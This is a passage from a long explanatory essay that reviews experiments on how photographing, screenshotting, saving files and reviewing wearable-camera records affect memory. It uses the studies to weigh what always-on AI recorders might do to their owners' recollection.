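That last figure is hard to interpret, because Snapchat took longer to use and some students may not have believed that the photos were gone. Soares and Storm therefore ran a better-controlled version with 51 students, who deleted some of the photos themselves straight after taking them and had 15 seconds to look at each painting after they had finished with the phone. The gap was 0.58 for photos they kept and 0.61 for photos they deleted. Neither trust in the camera to keep the photo nor lack of viewing time can easily explain the gap for deleted photos.

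The researchers also asked 31 of these students how taking a photo affects memory. About half thought that it helps, and 19 per cent thought that it harms. Of those who thought it helps, 62.5 per cent had just done worse on the paintings they photographed. People don't seem to notice the harm as it happens, so if a recorder's owner feels that it has improved their memory, that is weak evidence that it has.

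The pair returned to the subject in 2022 with three experiments on about 400 people, to test whether taking several photos harms memory less than taking one. Young (2022) reports in *Our memory is worse for things we've photographed* that the results did not settle the question. In one experiment, people remembered a painting worse after taking five photos than after taking none, but one photo made no difference. In the next, both one and five photos harmed memory, and one did more harm than five. People who took five photos of different parts of a painting still remembered it worse than people who only looked. The experiments also improved on the design of earlier studies, which had compared things the same person had and had not photographed. The new ones put photographers and non-photographers in separate groups, and photographing still impaired memory.

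### Screenshots

Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, found that easier ways of saving a picture impaired memory at least as much as harder ones, which is not what we would expect if cameras impaired memory by keeping people busy. Students saw pictures of artworks and later had to pick out each one from a set of three similar pictures, where guessing would give 33 per cent. In one experiment, they scored 78 per cent on pictures they had only viewed, 65 per cent on those photographed with an unfamiliar tablet and 63 per cent on those photographed with their own phone, so practice with the device didn't help. In another, they scored 76 per cent after viewing, 63 per cent after using the tablet and 54 per cent after taking a screenshot, which involves no lifting or aiming.

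Lurie and colleagues suspected that people associate screenshots with offloading. They asked 306 students about their latest photos and screenshots. The students said they had taken 31 per cent of the screenshots mainly so the phone could store information for them, compared with 19 per cent of the photos.

If people do leave things to their phones, they might gain something in return, such as attention for the next task. Fabrizio and colleagues looked for that gain in seven experiments published in August 2026. They recruited 892 students and preregistered every experiment, recording their designs and hypotheses before collecting data. The students viewed or screenshotted pictures on their own phones and, in most cases, took the test about ten to twenty minutes later. For experiments 3 to 5, the table compares separate groups, one that viewed the pictures and one that took screenshots.

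| Experiment | Students analysed | Score, viewed | Score, screenshotted | What else the researchers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | about 70% | 59.5% | Nothing else; it set the baseline | – |
| 2 | 69 | 78.0% | 69.5% | Do people know which pictures they saved? | Barely: 53.5% right for saved pictures and 71.3% for viewed ones, where guessing gives 50% |
| 3 | 129 | 87.9% | 60.8% | Do they do better at mental arithmetic afterwards? | No reliable difference |
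| 4 | 126 | 74.4% | 56.0% | Do they recognise the next set of pictures better? | No |
| 5 | 125 | 10.5% | 6.7% | Do they recall the next set better when they have to write it down? | Only with lenient scoring: 18.7% against 15.6% |
| 6 | 105 | 77.6% | 74.4% | Does a warning about the test change the cost? | No |
| 7 | 179 | 75.1% | 68.4% | Does the cost grow if they expect the test in a month? | No |

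Scores in experiment 5 are low because students had to recall the pictures without any options to choose from. Under the lenient scoring, students got credit for a picture even if they listed it under the wrong set.

Experiment 7 is the most direct test of deliberate offloading. The researchers told all the students that they could review their screenshots before the test. Half expected the test that day, and half expected it a month later, which would give them more reason to rely on their phones. Both groups then took it that day without their screenshots, and taking screenshots impaired memory by almost the same amount in each group.

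Students remembered the pictures they saved less well in all seven experiments, but the difference ranged from 3 to 27 percentage points, and the researchers cannot yet explain the range. Students moved through the pictures at their own pace, so some may have hurried past the ones they had saved. Lurie and colleagues timed students in one of their experiments and found that viewing a picture and taking a screenshot took about equally long, which makes that less likely. The pictures meant nothing to the students, and the test required them to tell very similar images apart.

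These limits make the phrase "digital amnesia" too strong. Lurie and colleagues compare the size of the students' drop in performance to the gap in recognition memory between patients with amnesia and healthy people. But patients with amnesia have trouble forming new memories of almost everything, while these students did worse on certain pictures and still chose correctly more than half the time.

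### People who choose their own photos

Not every experiment finds that taking photos impairs memory. Niforatos, Cinel and colleagues (2017), in *Can Less be More?*, mention a group that could not reproduce Henkel's result, and Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Photographic Memory*, found that taking photos improved memory for what people saw.

Barasch and colleagues sent 294 people round a museum exhibit of Etruscan artefacts with an audio guide. Half kept their phones and could take photographs. They were asked to take at least ten, but most took fewer. The others left their phones behind. None of the participants expected a memory test. Those with phones picked out the right artefact from three similar ones 67 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for those without. On facts from the audio guide, they scored 75 per cent against 78, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

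The researchers found a larger loss in memory for speech in an online experiment, where 298 people watched a 90-second video tour of a gallery with a spoken commentary. People given an on-screen button for taking photos scored 89 per cent on what they had seen, against 77 per cent for people without it, but only 49 per cent on what they had heard, against 57 per cent. Pooling all their studies, Barasch and colleagues estimated the gain in visual memory at 0.54 standard deviations and the loss in memory for speech at 0.26.

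Two further experiments suggest that the gain comes from searching for things worth a photo. In one, with 751 people, some expected the software to save their photos and others expected it to delete them. Both groups did equally well, so again it hardly mattered whether the photos would be kept. In the other, some people took only "mental photos", noting to themselves whenever they saw something they would have photographed. They remembered the pictures about as well as people who could take real photos. The benefit also extended, weakly, to things that people with cameras saw and chose not to photograph.

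The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Henkel told her students what to photograph, as did Soares and Storm and the screenshot researchers, so those students had no reason to search for things to photograph. They also saw one object at a time, with an instruction for each, so even the people without cameras knew where to look. In the video tour, a person without a camera could watch without paying close attention. Comparing separate groups can't fully explain the difference, since photographers also did worse than non-photographers in Soares and Storm's 2022 experiments. Nor can the delay, because Soares and Storm found impaired memory after only ten minutes.

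That leaves choice as the best candidate, though neither side has tested it directly. The cleanest test would let one person choose what to photograph and have a second person take exactly the same photos on command. If the first person remembered more, choosing would be the reason.

This evidence counts against passive recording. A device that saves everything leaves its owner nothing to choose, so the owner misses the benefit of searching for things to record. Quarrels like Tom and Anna's are also usually about what someone said, and people remembered speech less well when they took photos. Barasch and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that recording a sound clip might draw attention to speech and away from sights. If so, someone who presses Bee's button because a conversation matters might listen harder than usual.

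### If nobody presses a button

Three explanations for the cost remain in play, and more than one may be true. They have very different implications for passive recording.

If people remember less of what they photograph because they offload the memory to the camera, an always-on recorder would be worse, since it gives its owner a reason to forget the whole day rather than one painting. The experiments with deleted photos count against deliberate offloading. Soares and Storm allow that offloading could instead be automatic, with years of saving things having taught people to make less effort to remember whenever they take a photo, even one they know won't last. An owner might develop the same habit with a recorder after a year of finding that it usually has the answer, but a first-time wearer would not have it yet.

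Soares and Storm prefer another explanation, attentional disengagement. Taking a photo may make people feel that they have already dealt with the painting, so they stop looking closely even when they have plenty of time. Fabrizio and colleagues also lean toward this explanation, because their students remembered so poorly which pictures they had saved. If disengagement is the cause, the act of saving does the damage. A device that runs on a schedule, as Siri Recap does, should then do little harm to memory. Bee might do more, since one press at the start could cover an hour of conversation. The evidence for disengagement is mixed, because Diehl, Zauberman and Barasch found in 2016 that taking photos made people enjoy and engage with experiences more.

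Disrupted encoding is the simplest explanation. Framing a shot uses the hands, eyes and some attention, so less of the scene gets into memory. This probably explains part of the effect outside the laboratory. One student who took photos on a campus tour admitted to missing facts while making sure to get the picture. But disrupted encoding can't explain why taking a screenshot impairs memory more than taking a photo with a clumsy tablet, or why extra viewing time doesn't help. If it were the whole explanation, a device that works unattended would have no effect on memory.

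One experiment has tested passive recording, using a wearable camera. Niforatos and colleagues took 83 students on hour-long tours of their campus, in which a researcher showed them six things at each of ten places and told them a fact about each thing. Twenty students wore a Narrative Clip, a small camera that takes a picture every 30 seconds, much as SenseCam did. Another 20 had a phone and could take as many photos as they liked, 21 had a phone that allowed only 24 photos, and 22 had no camera. All the students knew it was a memory experiment, and those with cameras knew they could use the pictures later.

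A week later, before anyone looked at the pictures, the students recalled what they had seen. Those without a camera remembered 58 per cent of the items, the clip wearers 51 per cent, those with unlimited photos 48 per cent, and those with 24 photos 43 per cent. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between no camera and 24 photos was statistically reliable.

The clip wearers scored 7 points below the students without cameras, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points higher to about 18 points lower. That range includes both no effect and an impairment as large as the one from taking photos by hand. Reliably detecting a true gap of 7 points would take a little over a hundred people in each group. *Digital amnesia* (2026), Binghamton University's summary of the screenshot research, is therefore too confident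 in taking this result as a sign that automatic capture doesn't impair memory and that the act of taking a picture does.

The students' comments were also mixed. Several forgot that they were wearing the clip. One came to rely on it, and another said it was "like a second brain" that would catch whatever they missed, which describes offloading. Another kept turning to give it a better view. These four reactions would affect memory quite differently, and an average over 20 people hides those differences.

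No known experiment has done the same with a microphone, or with software that answers questions afterwards, so it is still unknown whether an AI recorder weakens its owner's unaided memory. The clip result is a reason to expect less harm to memory than a camera causes, but not to expect none.

### Saved files and the "Google effect"

Research on computer files is closer to what an AI recorder does, because it deals with words. It also has a worse reputation, and *Media, technology, and the sins of memory*, a scholarly review, lists headlines such as "How the Internet is ruining your memory". The idea behind these headlines goes back to a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who proposed that people treat the internet like a knowledgeable friend, remembering where to find information rather than the information itself.

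In their best-known experiment, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased later recalled more. Asking people to remember the statements made little difference. In another experiment, the computer filed each statement in a named folder, and people remembered the folders better than the statements. The tendency to forget what we expect to be able to look up became known as the Google effect. The security software company Kaspersky Lab promoted a more alarming phrase, "digital amnesia".

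McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* says the founding study "doesn't replicate very well". In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples, including the first experiment in Sparrow's paper. Thirteen held up, but Sparrow's did not. That experiment involved no saving: people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of printed words. They were slower when the words had to do with computers, and Sparrow and colleagues took this to mean that hard questions make people think of looking things up. The failed replication is good reason to doubt that effect, but it is much weaker evidence about the experiments with saved and erased statements.

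In 2021 J. N. Schooler and Benjamin Storm, who also worked on the photo experiments, reported that people remember saved trivia less well than deleted trivia if they see the saving as reliable. Offloading would predict that the effect depends on reliability, but the photo experiments did not show this. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Gong and Yang Yang found an overall effect of heavy internet searching. But it combined results on memory with measures of mental effort and of how highly people rate their own mental abilities, so it is poor evidence about saving in particular.

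The most hopeful result for people who keep records came from Storm and Sean Stone in 2015. People studied a list of words in a computer file, then either saved the file or closed it without saving before studying a second list. They remembered the second list better if they had saved the first, an effect Storm and Stone called saving-enhanced memory. Fabrizio and colleagues put the average benefit at 0.74 standard deviations. The effect disappeared when saving was unreliable, and also when the first file held too few words to interfere with the second. Saving probably helps because people who know a list is safe can stop rehearsing it, which leaves room for the next. The effect doesn't depend on computers, as people also remember a second printed list better after filing the first in a folder than after shredding it.

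Fabrizio and colleagues looked for the same benefit in screenshots and found almost none, probably because the participants had different goals. Storm and Stone's participants were holding a list in mind for a test they knew was coming, so it helped them to be able to stop. People who take a screenshot of a painting they don't plan to remember aren't making that effort.

A recorder might free Tom to pay attention to Anna in one respect. If he has been repeating a shopping list to himself throughout the washing-up, knowing that the device has heard the list should help him listen. But the experiments compare something people have saved with something new that they haven't, and an always-on recorder saves both. Once Tom trusts it with the shopping list, he has just as much reason to trust it with what Anna says, so the experiments don't show that he would listen to her more closely.

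### From half an hour to several years

Unlike surveys of device owners, these experiments can show that saving caused the differences in memory, because the researchers decided at random who saved what. They also measured memory instead of asking people how good it was. They withheld the saved material, which is the right way to find out what recording alone does to memory. But the test is harsh, because real owners can usually look things up, and some studies have found that looking back at pictures helps people remember.

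The small scale of these experiments makes them hard to apply to everyday memories. The longest gap between saving and testing was a week, after the campus tour, and most were under half an hour. The participants were mainly students looking at artworks they had no reason to care about. Tom cares about that Friday, and he has probably thought about it on the way to work and mentioned it to a friend. Each retelling strengthens his memory of the conversation, and perhaps his mistakes about it. The 7-point drop on a picture test might disappear for an event like that. But it might be largest for the minor remarks that nobody retells, which are often what people end up quarrelling about.

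Habit could weaken or strengthen the effect. Wearers may forget about the device within a week, as some of the students with clips did within an hour, and then behave as they would without it. Or they may learn through repeated successful searches that they no longer need to listen for dates and names. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't distinguish these possibilities, because the learning takes place afterwards.

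A long study would be feasible with current products. Participants would need access to their records, since nobody learns to rely on an archive they can't open. Researchers could give a few hundred people a recorder for a year and have it stay off on randomly chosen days without telling them which. Every month, they could ask the wearers about some recorded and some unrecorded days, with the archive locked. Wearers who had come to rely on the device would remember both kinds of day equally badly, because they would believe it was running on both. The main comparison would therefore be with a second group who had no recorder. If habitual reliance on the device harms memory, the gap between the groups should widen over the year.

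## Trials of reviewing a record of one's own life

Unlike the people in the experiments on photos and saved files, the owner of an AI recorder can look back at what was saved. Looking back might undo any harm that saving did, but it might also change the memory of an event weeks later.

People can usually say more about a day after looking at pictures of it, but this alone is weak evidence of recollection, since a stranger could also say something about the day from the same pictures. The pictures aid recollection if they bring back the event, along with thoughts and feelings the camera didn't record, rather than only giving people information about their past. Most of the trials used SenseCam or its successors, so nearly all the evidence concerns pictures and very little concerns speech.

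### Remembering a day and knowing about it

Abigail Sellen, who later wrote *Beyond Total Capture* with Steve Whittaker, had led an experiment on this distinction, reported in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (2007). Nineteen students wore a SenseCam from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on two consecutive days. The camera took about 640 pictures a day automatically, and the students took more by pressing a button, as if keeping a visual journal. The days just before and after served as controls.

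Three and ten days later, the students had two minutes to write down what they could recall of half a day: what happened, where, when and with whom. They marked each event as remembered, known (a weekly music lesson, for example) or guessed. They then put ten pictures in the order the camera had taken them and had two more minutes to add events. For the control days, the ten pictures came from another student's camera. Ten of the students took the test again after four months.

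Students remembered more events when they viewed their own pictures than when they viewed another student's. *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory*, by Silva, Pinho and colleagues, puts the gain at about two extra events. The gain seemed to shrink over the months, though with so few students the decline fell just short of statistical significance. Students could work out, rather than remember, as much about a day from their own pictures after four months as after three days, while another student's pictures helped them less over time.

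The difference makes sense, because a picture of a lecture room stays clear while the memory of the lecture fades. If the pattern holds over years, an old record would mostly let its owner know things about the past and would seldom help them remember it. The four-month result is shaky, however, because the researchers ran short of new pictures and reused pictures from the earlier tests. Some of what the students knew may have come from those sessions.

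Wearing the camera also helped the students' memory before they saw any pictures. After four months they remembered almost nothing of the control days but still remembered something of the camera days. Many recalled people commenting on the device or funny moments when they took a picture. This was a novelty effect, and it could inflate the results of any short trial of a new gadget, including an AI recorder. By the hundredth day, wearing the device is unlikely to make a day more memorable.

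The researchers had expected the pictures students chose to take to be better cues, but the automatic ones helped the students remember more events. One explanation is that people photograph what they would have remembered anyway, so the picture adds little. Choosing what to photograph may therefore improve memory of the scene, as Barasch and colleagues found, but produce a picture that is a poor cue later. The students' results are the best evidence so far for automatic capture, although the students couldn't frame their shots because SenseCam had no viewfinder.

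### Looking back at the end of the day

Sellen's students saw the pictures only when the researchers tested them. *The effects of end-of-day picture review* (2011), by Jason Finley, William Brewer and Aaron Benjamin, tested a routine closer to what a product might offer. A dozen students wore a SenseCam for five days, and on two of the five nights they watched a random selection of that day's pictures. The researchers tested them one, three and eight weeks later. Students recognised pictures from the reviewed days with more confidence and wrote longer descriptions when a picture prompted them. These were the two most informative of six measures, but both used pictures as the test, which favours days whose pictures the students had already seen. A longer description also need not be more accurate.

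*SenseCam reminiscence and action recall in memory-unimpaired people* (Seamon, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger trial, in which 144 students went on a walk that included unusual actions. Afterwards, some looked through SenseCam pictures, some used a diary and some had no aid. A week later, all three groups recalled the actions about equally well. Silva and colleagues object that nobody would wear a camera and then decline to look at the pictures when trying to remember. That is a fair point about how people use cameras, but the trial tested whether one early look strengthens later memory, and in healthy students it didn't.

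Results are better when people have the pictures in front of them, and the benefit seems to vary little with age. In *Supporting older and younger adults' memory for recent everyday events*, Ali Mair and colleagues asked people to recall events from an ordinary week two weeks later. Some saw only the title they had given the event, and others saw the title with SenseCam pictures, either in order or shuffled. Both age groups recalled more with the pictures, in either order. For *Memory for staged events*, the team arranged the event themselves, so they knew what had happened. People recalled more details when they looked at pictures than when they simply thought about the event. The gain was similar for young and old, though the older people still remembered less.

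### What happens to the things left out

Any review of a day is selective, and psychologists had reason to suspect that reviewing some events makes others harder to remember. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study word pairs such as "Fruit–Orange" and "Tree–Hickory", then practise recalling half the words from half the categories. On a test twenty minutes later, people did best on the words they had practised. They did worst on the other words from the same categories, worse even than on words from categories they hadn't practised. Recalling "orange" had made the other fruits harder to remember, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. They call the gain on the practised words the effect of retrieval practice.

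Wilma Koutstaal and colleagues reported a similar pattern with photographs in 1999. Looking at pictures of some events helped people recall those events and could make it harder to recall the others. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward tested the idea as a feature of lifelogging in *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (2018), using six experiments at the University of Essex.

The first experiment used the campus tour on which Niforatos and colleagues compared cameras. At each of ten stops, the guide commented on six objects, saying, for example, how many identical benches the campus had. Eight of the stops counted towards the results. Back in the laboratory, 40 of the students reviewed three of the six objects from each of four of these eight stops. They saw a photograph of each object for ten seconds, with the name of the stop and the first two letters of the answer, and tried to say what the object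 was and what the guide had said about it. After an unrelated task, they saw the name of each stop and had thirty seconds to write down its objects.

The students recalled 79.8 per cent of the objects they had reviewed, compared with a baseline of 59.7 per cent at places they hadn't reviewed at all. At places they had partly reviewed, they recalled only 52.9 per cent of the objects left out of the review.

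A student who reviewed three of the six objects at a place would recall, on average, 2.39 of those three (3 × 0.798) and 1.59 of the others (3 × 0.529), or 3.98 in all. Without any review, the student would recall 3.58 (6 × 0.597). Review raised recall of the reviewed objects by 0.60 and lowered recall of the others by 0.20, so the forgetting cancelled a third of the gain.

In the second experiment, 40 students went on a scavenger hunt with a phone. They photographed six things in each of eight categories, such as "something orange", and recorded a comment about each. In the afternoon they reviewed half the photos from half the categories. The table gives these results beside those of the first and fourth experiments, with the same sum for each.

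| Experiment | Reviewed | Left out | No review (baseline) | Recalled out of six, after a partial review | Recalled out of six, with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tour, three of six reviewed | 80% | 53% | 60% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1: the same students a week later | 66% | 40% | 44% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2: own photos, three of six reviewed | 80% | 51% | 66% | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4: own photos, one of six reviewed | 85% | 64% | 64% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
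| 4: own photos, five of six reviewed | 77% | 55% | 68% | 4.4 | 4.1 |

In the second experiment, reviewing did not increase the total amount students remembered. They remembered more of what they reviewed but less of what they didn't, and the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. Someone in their position would probably feel that the review had worked, because they would easily recall what they had reviewed and wouldn't think of what they had forgotten.

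The third experiment returned to word lists to test what controls the two effects. Practising a word six times instead of three increased the gain on that word without increasing the loss on others. Practising more of a category's words increased the loss on the rest without increasing the gain on the practised words. When students practised one word in six, the loss on the rest was 4 percentage points, small enough to be chance, and when they practised five in six it was 20 points. The size of the category made little difference. The fourth experiment confirmed this with the students' own photos, as the last two rows of the table show.

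In the fifth trial, 80 students took nine photos in each of nine categories and, in each category, ticked three to remember and three to forget. The software then scheduled the review to match their choices. Students recalled 77 per cent of the photos that they had ticked to remember and then reviewed six times. They recalled 36 per cent of the photos they had ticked to forget in categories where they reviewed everything else, compared with 47 per cent in categories with no review. The total recalled per category again hardly changed, from 4.7 of the nine photos without a review to 4.8 or 4.9 with one.

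The sixth experiment gave students the first two letters of each answer at the test. Their recall of the photos they wanted to forget still fell, from 43 to 37 per cent, but this loss was smaller than before and could have been chance. Psychologists have long disagreed about why the forgetting happens. Some think that recalling one item makes the brain suppress its rivals, so that they become harder to recall with any cue. Others think that the practised item comes to mind first and blocks the others. If blocking is part of the cause, a good cue can overcome it, and the two letters seem to have helped. With the letters, reviewing also raised the students' total recall by about half a photo per category.

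Across the six experiments, the average gain was about 25 points on reviewed items, and the average loss was about 8 points on related ones. These figures support the researchers' view that the review is promising.

### Letting software choose the highlights

An AI recorder that picks out each day's highlights also determines which parts of the day its owner will rehearse. How far the Essex result applies depends on what the owner does with the highlights. Cinel and colleagues had their students name each object and recall a comment about it. They also cite laboratory work in which people who saw items again without trying to recall them showed no such forgetting. When Tom glances at "Discussed taking Friday off" on Sunday night, he is doing something closer to rereading, so he would forget little of the rest of the conversation. He would also benefit less, since trying to recall something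 strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. This may also be why Seamon's students got no benefit from their pictures. A product that quizzed its owner every evening would probably strengthen memory of the highlights more, but also cause more forgetting of the rest.

Even a thorough review can impair memory for what it leaves out. Memory for the one photo that students left out of a nearly complete review was impaired more than memory for the five that they left out of a short one. An evening summary that covers everything in a conversation except one remark may be the worst kind for remembering that remark, though its owner will remember more in total.

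A remark unconnected to Anna's offer is probably more likely to be forgotten than her condition, "if work calms down". The condition was in the same sentence as the offer, and closely linked memories tend to resist this kind of forgetting, so recalling the offer might bring the condition back too. Suppose Tom also promised to ring the plumber, and the summary didn't mention it. After a few evenings of recalling the Friday, he may find that promise harder to remember. Anna, who has no summary, goes on remembering the conversation in her own way. The review could therefore make the couple's memories differ more, even if every line in it were true. No known experiment has tested this by giving a review to only one member of a pair.

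The loss may not last. In the Essex tour study, it had shrunk to 4 points after a week, which could be chance, while the gain was still 22 points. The one-week figures are hard to interpret, though, because all the students had already taken a full test and so had practised recalling everything. A nightly review would also keep renewing both effects, and nobody has tested one over a period of months.

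Cinel and colleagues see a use for this forgetting, since a person might want an unhappy or outdated memory to fade and could help it do so by reviewing everything around it. That seems harmless enough when the person chooses what to review, but Cinel and colleagues also expect that an advanced system might learn its user's preferences and choose the items itself. Dorri and Zwick worried about assistants that select which parts of the past to bring up. The Essex results add somewhat to that worry, because the selection can affect what the owner can recall without the assistant.

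### A museum tour, strengthened and distorted

Reviewing an event can also change the memory of that event. Peggy St. Jacques and Daniel Schacter showed this in 2013 by having people wear a camera on a museum tour. Later, they looked at pictures from their own camera, which reactivated their memories of the tour, and judged how closely those pictures were related to ones from a different tour of the same museum. Finally, they took a test on which stops they had visited.

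Reactivation made participants better at recognising the stops they had visited, especially when the pictures closely matched their experience of the tour. It also made them more likely to claim they had visited stops from the other tour.

Chow and Rissman (2017) describe in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of real-world autobiographical memory retrieval* a later version done in a brain scanner. Two days after the tour, people saw their own pictures and rated how strongly they relived each moment. After some of these trials, they saw a picture from the alternative tour. They took the recognition test two days later, and the results were much the same. False memories tended to come from trials in which people reported reliving the moment more strongly. Several brain regions that were active when people strengthened a true memory were also active when they formed a false one.

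One explanation is that recalling an event leaves the memory open to change until it settles again. This is useful when the new information is correct. In the museum study, it would have allowed a plausible picture from the same building to become part of the memory, because the picture was shown when the real visit was most vivid in people's minds.

Older adults made more false claims overall than younger adults, but reactivation unexpectedly had smaller effects on them, both helpful and harmful.

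The false pictures in the museum study were real photographs of real exhibits, and the participants only had to judge how they related to the tour. A recorder with accurate files could create much the same situation. If Tom asks about Sunday lunch with Anna's parents, the software might show him three similar Sundays side by side. The museum results suggest that as he relives the right one, details from the other two could enter his memory of it. Pictures and recordings that are themselves false are a further problem, which other experiments have studied.

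### Mrs B and later patients

The hopes for SenseCam came mostly from patients, especially Mrs B, a 63-year-old woman whose memory had suffered from limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that damages the brain's memory system. She wore the camera for notable events and reviewed the pictures fairly regularly afterwards, and her husband tested her on what she remembered. For other events they used a written diary in the same way. Emma Berry, Narinder Kapur and colleagues published the case in 2007. After reviewing pictures, Mrs B could recall about 80 per cent of an event, against 49 per cent with the diary. She still remembered the pictured events after three months without seeing the pictures, but after a month without the diary she remembered nothing of the events recorded in it.

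Hodges and colleagues, whose laboratory built the camera, report that she described thoughts and feelings that were not in the images, and conclude that she appeared to have true recollection of events from weeks and months before. Her husband confirmed that she recalled details the pictures didn't show.

Her husband's involvement in almost every part of the study weakens the result. He tested her, and her score depended on his own list of each event's main points. He had also been part of her life throughout those months and could have told her about any of the events. Chow and Rissman add that she may have been remembering the pictures, which she had seen many times, instead of the events. In a later brain scan, regions that people use to remember their own lives were more active when she recognised pictures from events she had reviewed by camera. This extra activity is encouraging, but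 repeated viewing could produce it too.

Later patients generally did well. Browne, Berry and colleagues, in *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, report on a woman with mild cognitive impairment who recalled twice as many details after six months with picture review as with a diary. In 2015 Emma Woodberry and colleagues found the same advantage in most of six people with Alzheimer's disease. Catherine Loveday and Martin Conway used the pictures only as cues, without rehearsal, with a patient whose amnesia came from a herpes infection of the brain. She still recalled more details of the surrounding circumstances than with a diary, and sometimes had what they called "Proustian moments", when a picture brought a flood of recollection.

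The largest trial randomly assigned 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to use SenseCam, keep a written diary or do another form of memory training. A week after the training ended, the SenseCam group had fewer symptoms of depression and managed everyday tasks better than before. Six months later, much of the improvement had faded.

Reviewers of this work view the results more favorably than the methods. Silva and colleagues found 25 studies of wearable cameras and memory, of which eleven were case studies. Most of those had no control group, and many of the group studies had fewer than 20 participants. Several came from conference proceedings where it was unclear how closely anyone had checked the work. A common control condition, in which patients judge whether a picture comes from their own life or a stranger's, is also too easy, because they can reject a picture of a stranger's kitchen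 without recollecting anything.

Diaries are a better comparison but an uneven one, because a camera produces hundreds of pictures and a diary contains only what someone wrote down. Chow and Rissman point out that a spouse or a researcher often wrote the entries, which ranged from a few notes to full accounts that included feelings. Romain Dassing and colleagues add in *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* that a diary is only as accurate as the memory of the patient who keeps it, so a patient can end up rehearsing a mistake. With pictures, a researcher can check what the patient remembers. In their own trial, patients and healthy volunteers wore a small camera for four days and reviewed each day in a different way. Two weeks later, both groups recalled more detail from the days they had reviewed with pictures.

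The evidence is good enough to justify trying a camera with people who have severe memory loss, since the likely harm is small and they would often remember nothing without it. It gives much weaker support for selling recorders to people with ordinary memories, who had less to gain in the trials and have more intact memories that a review could crowd out or distort.

### HippoCamera

HippoCamera, a smartphone app that Morgan Barense's laboratory at the University of Toronto developed for older adults, draws on the SenseCam work and on retrieval practice. Chris Martin and colleagues described it in 2022. The user films a moment they want to remember, for up to 24 seconds, and records a short spoken description of it. The app speeds up the video and plays it with the description. The faster playback imitates hippocampal replay, in which cells in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for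 forming memories, repeat the activity of a recent experience at a faster rate. The app later shows the user a few clips in a row and repeats them in sessions over days or weeks.

Martin and colleagues ran two experiments in which older adults filmed events and replayed some of the clips about eight times each, over two weeks in one experiment and ten weeks in the other. When participants later saw the clips and described everything they could remember, they gave about 50% more details for events they had replayed than for those they had only filmed. They also spoke about the replayed events more positively. Both benefits were still present three months later, after a period without the app. In brain scans, participants who recalled more detail showed more distinct patterns of hippocampal activity for different events.

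Participants filmed both sets of events, so neither the novelty of filming nor the choice of a memorable moment can explain the difference between them. This design is stronger than that of most SenseCam trials. The replays must have caused the difference, but they include the owner's own voice describing what happened, so some of the detail recalled later could come from that description.

HippoCamera users decide what to keep, say in their own words why it matters, and return to it several times. An AI recorder that runs all day and summarises the results automatically does these steps for its owner, but doing them may be part of what helped HippoCamera users. Software that writes the cue for the owner would therefore need its own trial.

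### Remembering an event or relearning it

Silva and colleagues argue that a picture from any of these devices improves memory only if it brings back something more than it shows, such as a thought, a smell, or what happened just after the shutter closed. Otherwise, they say, it only compensates for a poor memory. They found that few of the 25 studies had tested for this, and called the evidence "weak, though positive".

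The case of a thirteen-year-old boy with amnesia shows how relearning can look like recollection. Researchers walked him round a university campus with a SenseCam, told him facts along the way and reviewed the pictures with him. Weeks later a picture prompted him to say, "Longest corridor in Europe. I have been there." The statement was true, but he may have relearned it without recollecting the visit. He also began to claim that he had visited other places with prominent columns, because he had learned from his pictures that he had been somewhere with columns.

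Healthy people do something similar, but more skilfully. One of Finley's students described a picture as showing a walk to a language class and explained, "I know this because the tree angle is very dramatic". The student had worked out the time of day from the light, and anyone who knew the student's timetable could have done the same.

Several methods can separate remembering an event from knowing that it happened, but none is perfect. Sellen's "remember" and "know" labels rely on people's own judgement, and the museum visitors show that people can have a strong sense of reliving an event while forming a false memory. Her ordering task was harder to fake. Students put their own pictures in order better than chance but could not do so with other people's, so the pictures alone did not reveal the order. The students could still have worked it out from familiarity with their own routine.

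Details that a photo doesn't show are better evidence of memory than details it does, if someone can check them. Loveday and Conway looked for such details in their patient, and Mair's team found them in healthy adults recalling ordinary events. Researchers can confirm the details if they stage the event, as Mair did later, but not if the event is ordinary. The Essex study could have provided the strongest test, because a photo of a bench doesn't show what the guide said about it. The researchers had students try to recall the guide's comments during the review, but counted only the objects in the final scores.

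One man's record gives a rough idea of how much pictures can help people recollect over a longer time. CG, a healthy man, had worn a SenseCam every day for two and a half years and collected 2,579,455 pictures of 29,301 events. When researchers showed him pictures of 50 randomly chosen events, he recollected seven (14 per cent) and could say who was there, where it was and what happened. Silva and colleagues note that the case appears only second-hand, in brief reports, and most of the events were presumably dull. The case is still the longest individual trial in this literature, and it fits Sellen's finding that people can still learn about their past from pictures that no longer help them remember it.

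Whether someone remembers a fact or has relearned it from a record often makes no difference. Tom can find his keys either way. It matters a lot in a disagreement, because only a recollection is a source independent of the record. If Tom has read "Anna will take Friday off" in a summary every few weeks since October, he may honestly say that he remembers her promising. But his agreement with the summary proves nothing, because his memory came from it. Anna could ask him for something the summary doesn't contain, such as what she was doing when she said it, or whether she sounded pleased. If he remembers that she sighed, he has retained something from the conversation that the recorder didn't keep.

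## Experiments with false or altered records

Most of the pictures that people reviewed in the SenseCam trials were accurate, and researchers measured how much the pictures helped. Tom's summary is wrong, and rereading it could give him a false memory. The risk to other owners depends on how often machine records contain errors and how people respond to errors they have no reason to suspect. Psychologists have studied false records for decades, but there are few good measurements of how often a wearable's record is false.

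### How often machine records are wrong

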